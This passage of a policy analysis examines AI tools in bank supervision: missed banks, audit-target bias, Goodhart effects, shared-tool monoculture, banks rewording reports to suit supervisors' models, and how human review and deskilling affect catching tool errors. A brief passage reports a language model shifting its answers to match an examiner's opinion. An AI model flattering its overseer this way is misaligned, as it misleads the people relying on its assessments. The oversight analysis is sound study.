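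The damage is greatest if the four missed banks share a weakness, such as dependence on a single source of funding. Suppose the number of troubled banks with this weakness grows to 12 while the other 16 troubled banks stay the same. The tool now catches 16 of the 28 troubled banks, or 57 per cent. But it still flags about 65 banks, inspectors still find 16 of those in trouble, and staff are still unaware of any misses.

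*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), which reports machine-learning experiments unconnected with finance, notes that checking cases by priority creates this kind of bias even before conditions change. One correction it tests gives more weight to cases that had a small chance of being checked. For example, an inspected bank that had a one-in-ten chance of inspection would count as ten banks. This can't help with the four missed banks, which had no chance of inspection.

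### The evidence from US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has the same problem, because it finds out whether a tax return was wrong only by auditing it. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, avoided this problem by using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers that the agency carried out for research. They also had data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. They estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

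Part of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. The IRS selects these audits largely automatically. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audits of the same share of claimants, 1.45 per cent, but with different targets. The simulated audits targeted either the tax credits people had wrongly claimed or all the tax they had underreported, including tax on hidden business income.

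| How the agency picks claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its practice for tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows based on actual amounts show that the choice of target matters even with perfect predictions, although no agency could select returns this way because it would need to know the audit results in advance. Changing the target reverses the racial gap and changes what auditors find. Among the returns selected for predicted underreported tax, 84 per cent had understated business income, compared with 31 per cent of those selected for predicted overclaims. Underreported tax averaged $10,164 in the first group and $5,952 in the second. An agency that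 selects returns for overclaimed credits will therefore miss much of the understated business income, however accurate its model is.

An authority that supervises banks makes a similar choice when it defines what counts as trouble. If it trains a tool to predict bank failure, the tool may never flag a bank that overcharges its customers, because the extra profit makes the bank less likely to fail.

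Imperfect prediction can add to the effect of the target. The racial gap is wider when the simulation uses predicted overclaims than when it uses actual ones. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data may predict errors better for one group than for the other. A supervisor's model could likewise send inspectors to the banks whose problems are easiest to predict, even if other banks have worse ones.

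The agency also had a financial reason for its choice. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and changing the target would raise the cost of these audits almost tenfold. Supervisors face a similar temptation, because checking a bank's capital return is cheaper than finding out whether its board challenges the chief executive.

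The IRS keeps the details of how it selects returns confidential, so the researchers infer its target partly from public documents and partly from how closely their simulation of overclaimed credits matches the real audits. They also don't follow a model through several rounds of retraining, so they haven't measured the feedback in the 1,000-bank example. But they show, with unusually good data, that the choice of target can direct an agency's attention away from a whole class of violations.

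### When markets change after training

A model can also become outdated because the world changes, for example when customers start moving deposits by phone in minutes instead of queuing at a branch. Supervision itself can change how banks behave. Suppose a tool gives a high weight to property loans, and banks notice that inspectors arrive when these loans pass a certain share of total lending. Some banks will lend less to developers. Others may lend to investment funds that lend to developers, and report this as lending to financial firms, which lowers the ratio that the tool uses without reducing the risk.

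This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control behaviour. The breakdown can be hard to notice. If the catch rate in the example of 1,000 banks fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the tool would flag 59 banks instead of 65, and staff might take the lower number as good news.

But banks don't always respond to a tool by hiding risks. Degryse and colleagues found that some banks in Brazil improved their reporting after a tool drew attention to a neighbouring bank.

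### Danielsson's theory of AI and financial crises

The economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors have developed these concerns into a general theory. According to Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, AI works best where data are plentiful, rules are fixed and objectives are clear. They think most day-to-day supervision of individual firms meets these conditions, including the control of fraud and risk management. But they argue that the prevention of system-wide crises fails on every count:

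- Crises are rare. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has one in about one year out of 43.
- Each crisis differs in its details, so authorities find out which data mattered only afterwards. In 2008 the key channel was sub-prime mortgages packaged into complex securities.
- Firms change their behaviour when authorities act. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the 1970s, when governments tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Once wages and prices adjusted, they got the inflation without the extra jobs.
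- An instruction such as "keep the financial system stable" is too vague for a machine to optimise.

The theory also explains why authorities might use AI for such work anyway. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), which the two wrote with Robert Macrae, describes how trust in AI grows gradually. Staff see a tool do well on simple tasks, and the authority is tempted to give it harder ones because of the savings. But a good record at spotting faulty returns is little evidence that the tool can recognise the start of a crisis.

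Danielsson and Uthemann also believe that AI helps those who evade supervision more than those who supervise, because an evader needs only one loophole while the authority has to watch the whole system. They compare risk to a balloon that expands in one place when squeezed in another.

None of this is based on data about how authorities' tools have performed, and two parts of it seem too strong. The claim that every crisis is a surprise is partly true by definition, because a crisis that authorities foresaw and prevented never enters the record. Danielsson and Uthemann also say that all crises come from the same basic weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, and supervisors could use a model to monitor those. The line between routine supervision and crises is also less clear than they suggest. Predicting a single bank's failure would count as routine, but few authorities see enough failures to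 train a model well, so the theory may understate the problem in such cases.

### When many supervisors share a tool

Suppose three authorities each oversee part of the same banking group, and each has a 0.2 probability of missing a problem in it. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If they use the same tool in the same way and their errors are identical, the probability is 0.2, or 25 times as high.

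Sharing the tool doesn't make any single authority worse at finding the problem. On average, 0.6 of the three authorities miss it whether their errors are identical or independent. The chance that all three catch it is higher with identical errors, at 80 per cent compared with 51 per cent. But when their errors are identical, no authority can notice what the others missed. This matters if an authority that finds the problem would tell the others, as the supervisors of an international bank normally should.

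The errors of real tools probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that no tool can detect the problem, and the rest of each authority's 0.2 probability of missing it comes from independent errors. The probability that all three miss it is then just over 0.1, more than 12 times the figure for fully independent errors. Separate tools therefore lose most of their protective value even if only half of the misses have a common cause.

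Different AI tools are likely to share some causes of error. Most of the authorities that Boeddu and colleagues surveyed outsource critical IT and AI infrastructure, typically to a small set of global vendors. According to an article on VoxEU, authorities can adapt the main vendors' general-purpose models at a manageable cost because the vendors have already paid for the most expensive training. Tools with different names may therefore run on the same language model. Within the ECB, Machado wants tools that prove useful in one team to become available to all, so that quality rises everywhere. That is a good reason to share tools, but sharing them also spreads any weakness they have.

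Danielsson and his co-authors call such uniformity a monoculture. They worry mainly about private firms, which may all adopt the same few methods of managing risk. These methods work well most of the time but are vulnerable to the same surprises. Danielsson's presentation *AI and financial stability* (2025) still lists monoculture among the four main channels through which AI creates systemic risk. Supervisors might add to this danger if they bought their tools from the same vendors as banks, because their checks could then fail where the banks' own checks fail.

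Yet Danielsson and Uthemann also recommend that authorities share more. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they suggest that authorities in several countries could share a single AI engine, perhaps to detect money laundering. Each authority would train the model on its own data and pass on only the model's weights, so it would not have to share confidential data. The engine would learn from many more cases than any one authority has, which should make rare events less of a problem, but all the authorities using it would be exposed to whatever it still missed.

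Whether a shared engine or separate tools work better depends on the problem. Suppose a shared engine misses 5 per cent of problems, while three separate tools each miss 20 per cent and make independent errors. For frauds that affect one country at a time, the shared engine is clearly better. For a weakness in an international bank, where only one authority needs to find it, separate tools are safer because all three would miss it in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Data are lacking on how often supervisors' tools make the same mistakes.

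### When firms write for the machine

Companies already have good reason to consider how software will analyse their reports. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Many investors use software to measure how negative a report sounds.

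In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) find that companies that expect more machine readers make their filings easier for software to process and avoid language that algorithms treat as negative. To test whether machines were the cause, the researchers used two events that changed how software reads: the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's list of words that count as negative in financial texts, and the 2018 release of the language model BERT. Companies' responses to these events support the view that they were adapting to machines. The effect was stronger among companies that had more to gain from adapting or less to lose.

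This peer-reviewed evidence shows that firms change their wording when investors use machines to read it, but it doesn't cover supervisors. A fall in measured negativity also doesn't prove that companies hid anything, since a company can describe the same loss in milder words and still report the right figure. Supervisors can demand documents that investors never see and punish false statements, so banks may have less room to adapt. But banks also have a strong incentive to soften their reports, because a milder report could spare them an inspection.

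Even without access to the supervisor's tool, a bank can run a draft report through a similar commercial model, ask what a critical reader would object to, and revise the text until no objections remain. A bank might do this simply to make its report clearer, but a dishonest one could use it to find out which problems it has to phrase more carefully.

The process is harder to control when both the bank and its supervisor use AI. Suppose a bank's risk managers write a memo warning that the bank depends on a few large depositors. The bank's language model drafts the official risk report from dozens of such memos and reduces the warning to a phrase about "monitoring funding concentration". The supervisor's tool finds a passage on funding risk, as the rules require, and marks the section as complete. The supervisor reads only the tool's summary, so she never sees the warning, even though nobody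 has lied. A better supervisory tool wouldn't recover it, because the report no longer contains the details.

Machado worries about this kind of "AI talking to AI". He recommends that supervisors sample the raw data, compare what banks write with independent indicators, and question anything that looks too neat. These precautions are sensible, but he offers no evidence of how common the problem is or how well they work.

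### Would human supervisors see more?

Human supervisors have shared blind spots too. US examiners gave good ratings to fast-growing banks before the 2008 crisis, and Silicon Valley Bank had a satisfactory rating when it failed. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, nobody could see the whole market for complex credit securities in 2008, because each authority held only its own part of the data.

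Older ways of choosing whom to inspect can also be skewed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of audits, cites a study in which complaints predicted how firms performed at later inspections. But some people are more likely to complain than others, and researchers have found biases in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An authority that relies on complaints may overlook harm to people who don't know they can complain.

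Tools can also widen coverage. An authority that inspected 65 of the 1,000 banks at random would expect to find one or two in trouble, while the tool finds 16. Tools can also cover documents that no team has time to read and the small firms that the FCA wants an AI agent to supervise. A tool with a blind spot may still be much better than no supervision.

The fairest comparison is with the banks that experienced examiners would have picked. Suppose their 65 inspections would have found 12 troubled banks, including three of the four that the tool misses. If the authority replaces their choices with the tool's, it finds 16 troubled banks instead of 12, but misses the three that only the examiners would have found. If it inspects the banks on both lists, it finds 19, but has to carry out more inspections. The risk of a blind spot therefore depends heavily on whether the tool replaces the examiners'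 search or adds to it.

Disagreement among human examiners also has some value. Federal and state examiners in the US apply different standards, which may be unfair to banks but gives the authorities a second chance to notice a problem. A shared AI tool treats banks more equally, but it would probably repeat its mistakes at the next inspection.

### What would settle the question?

Danielsson, Machado, and Boeddu et al. all warn about the risks of AI in supervision, but none of them describes a supervisory failure traced to an AI tool. This is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities have used AI in core supervision for long and such a failure would be hard to trace. If a bank fails because a tool never flagged its problems, there may be no document to criticise, and an inquiry would have to ask why nobody looked for them.

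A good test would compare two groups of similar banks. In one group, staff would use the tool to decide which banks to inspect, and in the other they would decide without it. In both groups, inspectors would also examine a random sample of the banks that staff had not chosen, without knowing their scores. Researchers could then estimate how many troubled banks each approach missed and whether the missed banks had something in common. Both matter, because a tool might halve the number of missed banks and still leave a blind spot if the remaining missed banks were all of one kind.

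*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on research methods, uses a similar design to check how a language model classifies records. A person reads every record that the model flags or marks as ambiguous, along with a random sample of the rest, and the errors in the sample are used to correct the model's results for the records nobody read. This can take a lot of data. In one of the paper's simulations, a pilot of 400 records contained only four misses, too few to tell whether misses or false alarms were the bigger problem.

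In the example of 1,000 banks, the tool misses four. If inspectors examined 50 of the 935 unflagged banks at random, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of those four. An authority would therefore need to carry out such inspections for many years or pool its results with those of other authorities.

A cheaper alternative is to store every score a tool produces. When a bank later gets into serious trouble, staff can check whether the tool had flagged it and whether other missed banks had the same weakness. This takes years, and the results would depend partly on supervisors' decisions about which banks to close. But it would reveal some misses that don't appear in an authority's inspection records.

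## Do supervisors catch a tool's mistakes when they have the last word?

When authorities describe their AI tools, they usually add that a person makes the final decision. They expect this person to stop the tool's bad outputs before they affect a bank, and perhaps to notice what the tool has missed.

A supervisor might use a tool that reads board candidates' questionnaires and flags possible conflicts of interest. If the tool flags a shareholding that a candidate sold years ago, and an expert copies the flag into her assessment without checking the date, she makes an error of commission by following a wrong output. She makes an error of omission if she asks no questions about another candidate, whose wife runs a company that borrows from the bank, because the tool didn't flag him. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or on the absence of a flag,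 instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. The expert would make it if she ignored a correct flag about an undisclosed directorship because she distrusts the software.

An authority can't solve the problem by telling staff to trust the tool less, because they would reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a tool, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Supervisors work under all three conditions, so it is hard to guess whether they more often follow wrong outputs or reject right ones.

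### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provision for a loan is too low, and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the wrong answers and overrides 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Tool right | 855 | 45 | 900 |

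After the review, 70 + 45 = 115 answers are wrong, so the error rate has risen from 10 to 11.5 per cent. The reviewer has some skill, since she is six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But there were nine times as many right answers as wrong ones to begin with, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *o* the share of right answers she wrongly overrides, then:

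*final error rate* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *o* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, *c* has to be more than nine times *o*; if it is wrong in 2 per cent, *c* has to be more than 49 times *o*. A reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of right answers would cut a 30 per cent error rate to 24.5 per cent, but would raise a 10 per cent error rate. To lower the 10 per cent rate, the reviewer would need to correct more than 45 per cent of the errors, or wrongly override fewer than about 3.3 per cent of the right answers.

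The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If each error she corrects would have done twice as much harm as each one she adds, her 30 corrections prevent 60 units of harm and her 45 new errors cause 45. Review is then worthwhile if the difference justifies her time. The formula also assumes that whenever she rejects a wrong answer, she replaces it with the right one. That is true of yes-or-no questions, but a reviewer who rejects a wrong risk score of 2 may replace it with an equally wrong 4.

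Averages can also hide which errors remain. In the earlier example of 1,000 banks, the tool flagged 65, of which 16 were in trouble, and missed four other troubled banks. Suppose a reviewer looks only at the flagged banks and clears 30 of the 49 false alarms, but also two of the banks in trouble. Total mistakes fall from 53 to 25, but the number of missed troubled banks rises from four to six. She would have to examine banks that the tool didn't flag to correct its omissions.

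### What officials do with advice

Research on public officials doesn't support the idea that people simply obey computers. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But the comparison tests only whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, so it would not detect people who follow bad advice from both.

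One of the experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. This tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. The childcare benefits scandal had broken shortly before and may have made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination.

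*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related pattern from an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. This gives some protection against a faulty tool, because an officer who knows better won't follow it, but it also means that a good tool does little to correct an officer who is wrong.

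Bank supervisors may hold stereotypes, such as that small rural lenders are badly run or that fast-growing banks have good managers. An examiner who believes the second might welcome a low risk score for a fast-growing bank and find reasons to dismiss a high one. The tool would then fail to correct the kind of leniency towards fast growth that US examiners showed before 2008. A language model could make this worse because, as Young's tests showed, its answers may shift to match the examiner's opinion without any indication that they have.

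People sometimes catch a tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied US child-welfare workers who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with their own information about the family. An examiner who has just been inside a bank can make a similar comparison, but someone who monitors forty banks from the same returns that the model uses has no separate information to check it against.

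### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks ranged from recognising birds to spotting fake hotel reviews. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is how most supervisory authorities say their staff work.

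The researchers express each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, using only the better of the two would have been more accurate.

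The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. A set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI illustrates the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
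| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. With hotel reviews, the participants were barely better than chance, so they could hardly judge which of the AI's answers were wrong. People may also have little to correct when the AI is much better than they are, because it tends to fail only on cases that they get wrong too.

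If this pattern holds in supervision, examiners should improve a tool's forecasts when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. US examiners predicted which banks would fail within a year slightly better than a model based on the banks' accounts, but they did worse over longer periods. Their review might therefore improve short-term warnings but make long-term ones worse. Nobody seems to have tested this with examiners who see the model's score before they decide.

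The type of task also mattered. The combination lost performance in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and gained in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), although the gain was not statistically significant. Deciding whether a board candidate is suitable is a choice between fixed options, while drafting the letter that informs the bank is a creative task.

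These averages are a poor guide to any single tool, because results varied enormously between experiments. AI alone may also be the wrong comparison for many supervisory decisions. If the law or the authority's policy requires a person to decide on a capital requirement, the authority has to choose between staff with the tool and staff without it, and the evidence there favours the tool. For jobs that software could do alone, such as choosing which loan files to open, the comparison with AI alone is fair, and an authority should ask what the human review is for.

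### Professionals and language models

Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate the wide use of chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
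| Compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis finds the same pattern with a different kind of AI. However, only 171 of its 1,955 effects come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the lower row uses a small part of the data. AI agents also did most of the work, from finding the papers to extracting the figures. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Still, the agreement with the 2024 analysis, which people carried out, makes a large error less likely.

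Most participants in these experiments did not work as supervisors or in similar jobs. Doctors are perhaps the best comparison, because they also combine incomplete evidence into a judgement with serious consequences. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials with doctors. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well on its own. In 2025 Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on patient-care tasks but made them slower. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI improved diagnoses whether doctors consulted it for a first or a second opinion.

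In the two later trials, doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone either. This is a reason to doubt that a highly trained professional automatically improves a language model's answer by reviewing it. It isn't evidence that the doctors made the answers worse, since a trial can miss a real difference.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' trust in language models' outputs with whether those outputs were correct. For a model that reasoned without outside tools, doctors trusted 67 wrong outputs (27.4 per cent) and distrusted 37 correct ones (52.9 per cent). The first percentage seems to be a share of all trusted outputs and the second a share of all distrusted outputs, which would make the totals 245 and 70.

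On that reading, 100 of the 315 outputs were wrong, and the doctors distrusted 33 of those. They also distrusted 37 of the 215 correct outputs. If they had overridden every output they distrusted, and always found the right answer when the model was wrong, they would have removed 33 errors and added 37. That is close to the break-even point in the formula above, even though this model was wrong much more often than the tool in the invented example. But doctors can distrust an output without overriding it, and with a real patient they might order another test before deciding.

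### Do explanations make people better reviewers?

Explanations might help a reviewer catch a tool's errors, since a bad reason should make her suspicious and a good one should reassure her. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that explanations improved people's performance in earlier studies, including one on loan defaults. But in each of those studies the AI alone did better than people with the AI, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their performance. The improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors.

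To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and a further group also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the software usually explained its answer by highlighting the words or sentences that supported it. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy and could not get the top ones just by following the AI.

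On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on this, and people who also saw highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains in accuracy were offset by losses. Explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the quality of the software's explanations was probably not the main problem.

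Highlighting can mislead a hurried reader. A review may praise a book for a paragraph and then turn against it. If the software highlights the praise, the reader may stop there and miss the criticism. An inspector who reads only the passage a tool cites runs the same risk.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlighting the words behind its answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent compared with showing its confidence alone. Most of these mistakes were obvious to people, and Bansal and colleagues think that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few. Participants could learn quickly because they found out after every answer whether they had been right. Supervisors rarely get such quick feedback, especially on low risk scores.

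Later results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, working with AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. Explanations can improve performance and still lead people to accept the tool's answers uncritically. Suppose they make the reviewer in the opening example accept more of everything, so that she corrects only 15 per cent of the tool's errors but wrongly overrides only 2 per cent of its right answers. The final error rate falls from 11.5 to 10.3 per cent, so an experiment would show a benefit, even though she now misses 85 of the tool's 100 errors instead of 70.

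The 2026 result may also have another cause. Experiments in which the AI's output comes with an explanation may differ from the others in many ways, such as how capable the AI is, and the researchers describe their comparisons between types of experiment as exploratory.

The evidence from medicine is less favourable. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. The Dutch police officers, by contrast, trusted the tool's recommendations no more with an explanation than without one.

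Explanations do seem to influence people who read them closely. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, doctors ranked competing outputs by how far they would rely on them. They ranked the output of a model that used outside tools first in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, but in only one of the 50 where they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented. They also made errors of trust less often with this model, whose use of tools they could verify, than with one that only reasoned. The two models differed in other ways, so verifiability may not be the reason. But the result fits the idea that an explanation helps most when it points the reviewer to something she can check for herself, such as a citation or a named loan file, rather than only giving her fluent reasons to agree with.

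### Can human review make a bad tool acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, and the rest were official guidance or documents about two controversial risk-assessment tools in the US. One such rule is the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that involve facial recognition.

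Green argues that these rules rest on an untested assumption, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the rules require. In February 2025 he added a practical reason, telling the Financial Times that human overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm, because they give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to junior staff. Suppose a supervisory authority wants to buy an early-warning model that nobody can explain and that has a poor record on small banks. Its lawyers object, but they give way when the vendor replies that an examiner will approve every score, although this makes the model no more reliable. When a wrong score later leads to an undeserved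 capital requirement, the authority can blame the examiner who approved it, even though she had 20 minutes and no way to check the score.

The best argument for giving a person the last word is that she can do more than catch errors. She can listen to a bank's objections, consider facts that no dataset contains, and make exceptions for unusual cases. Green accepts that people value this kind of discretion in government. The child-welfare workers show that reviewers can catch errors when they have information of their own, and supervisors often have a good deal of it. Requiring human review may therefore be sound where the reviewer is well informed and has enough time, even if it fails elsewhere.

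This reply defends human review in some cases, but not the rules Green criticises, because they rarely require a check that the reviewer has enough time or information. He doesn't want to abolish human review, but proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned review works, and wait for public approval before using the tool. Public approval may be difficult for a supervisor's confidential models. But a supervisor could provide the evidence by measuring how often its staff correct a tool and how often they are wrong to do so. Until it has done this, the fact that a human makes the final decision is little evidence that the procedure works well.

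### When staff leave a tool unused

Reviewers who never open a tool can't be misled by its mistakes. Prenio (2024), in *Peering through the hype*, asked 32 authorities how their suptech had fared after they introduced it. Seventy-two per cent had at least one tool they considered successfully deployed, but only 53 per cent had one that was critical, meaning staff needed it to carry out all or part of a supervisory process. As in his later survey, the respondents were keener on suptech than most authorities, so the figures are probably lower elsewhere. The survey counted authorities, not tools, so it doesn't show what share of suptech tools staff leave unused.

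Interviews with eight of the authorities suggest why staff neglect some tools. One authority built software to analyse board minutes, but supervisors had to ask a separate data unit to run it. The developers had trained it on only two and a half years of minutes from a few firms, and it failed to capture the main ideas. Another authority put all its supervisory data in one place. More staff than expected were interested, but few knew the query language needed to access it. Supervisors were slow to adopt a tool that drafted internal reports and letters to firms because they lacked confidence in it. Prenio adds that staff may resist tools that identify risks because they can take the results as criticism of their competence.

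Some of these are good reasons to ignore a tool and some are not. Staff who avoid the software for board minutes because it misses the point are using their judgement, but those who avoid it because they would have to email another department would avoid an excellent tool too. An outside observer could not tell the two groups apart. A supervisor who dismisses a correct warning because it embarrasses her has made the error of algorithm aversion, even if she feels she is judging independently, and the bank's problems will grow. To show that its staff use sound judgement, an authority would need evidence that they reject a tool's outputs more often when the outputs are wrong.

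Heavy use is no better as evidence that supervisors catch a tool's mistakes, because staff can use a tool heavily and accept every output without reading the file. Yet almost all the authorities that assess whether a tool has succeeded look at how much staff use it, and more than a third look at the time it saves. Only a small minority count the supervisory problems it identifies.

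## Do authorities lose expertise when tools take over the work?

A supervisor who has the final say can correct a tool's mistakes only if she can tell good work from bad, a skill she learned by doing the work herself. If a tool now does most of that work, she may slowly lose the skill.

Suppose an authority has a language model read banks' loan files and draft the assessments. It could then lose expertise in four ways:

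- Experienced staff forget. An examiner who hasn't read a whole loan file for five years may overlook an inflated property valuation that she would once have noticed.
- Juniors never learn. A recruit who has only edited the model's drafts may not know what a careful assessment involves.
- Unwritten knowledge leaves with people. A colleague who knows that one bank's risk managers speak frankly only when their boss is out of the room retires without telling anyone.
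- The authority can no longer specify, check or replace its tool. When the contract runs out, nobody can say what a good assessment should contain, so the authority has to take the vendor's word for it.

No published study appears to have measured deskilling among financial supervisors, for example by having examiners assess loan files unaided before an AI tool arrives and again some years later. The World Bank's warning about institutional knowledge is therefore a prediction. The closest evidence comes from accountants, doctors and programmers, and from supervisors who lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to AI.

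### Why automation removes the practice people need

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the basic problem with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. When engineers automate a process, they often leave a person to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. But people lose physical skills they don't use, and they remember knowledge better the more often they need it. They also develop a useful understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore be out of practice when she has to take over. This usually happens when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than normal operation does.

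Supervisors rarely have to react within seconds, so they can often look up what they have forgotten or ask a colleague. But a bank run may leave them only hours. Bainbridge also noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has followed a bank only through a tool's summaries may similarly need time to get to know it when it gets into trouble.

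Automation can also make the remaining work harder, because it takes away the easy parts. Suppose a junior supervisor assesses 40 board candidates a year, and 34 are routine. If a tool clears the routine cases, she sees only six candidates, all difficult. She has fewer chances to learn what an ordinary candidate looks like, which she needs to know to recognise an unusual one.

Skill loss may take a long time to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations would lack those skills. If 10 per cent of an authority's staff leave each year and recruits replace them, 81 per cent of the staff who were there before the tool remain after two years, 48 per cent after seven and 21 per cent after fifteen. An authority that evaluates its tool after two years would mostly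 be testing reviewers who learned the job without it.

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and does not measure how fast people forget. She mentions one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them. Some financial supervisors who leave a tool unused may feel the same way, and doing the work themselves keeps them in practice.

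### An accounting firm that forgot how to do its work

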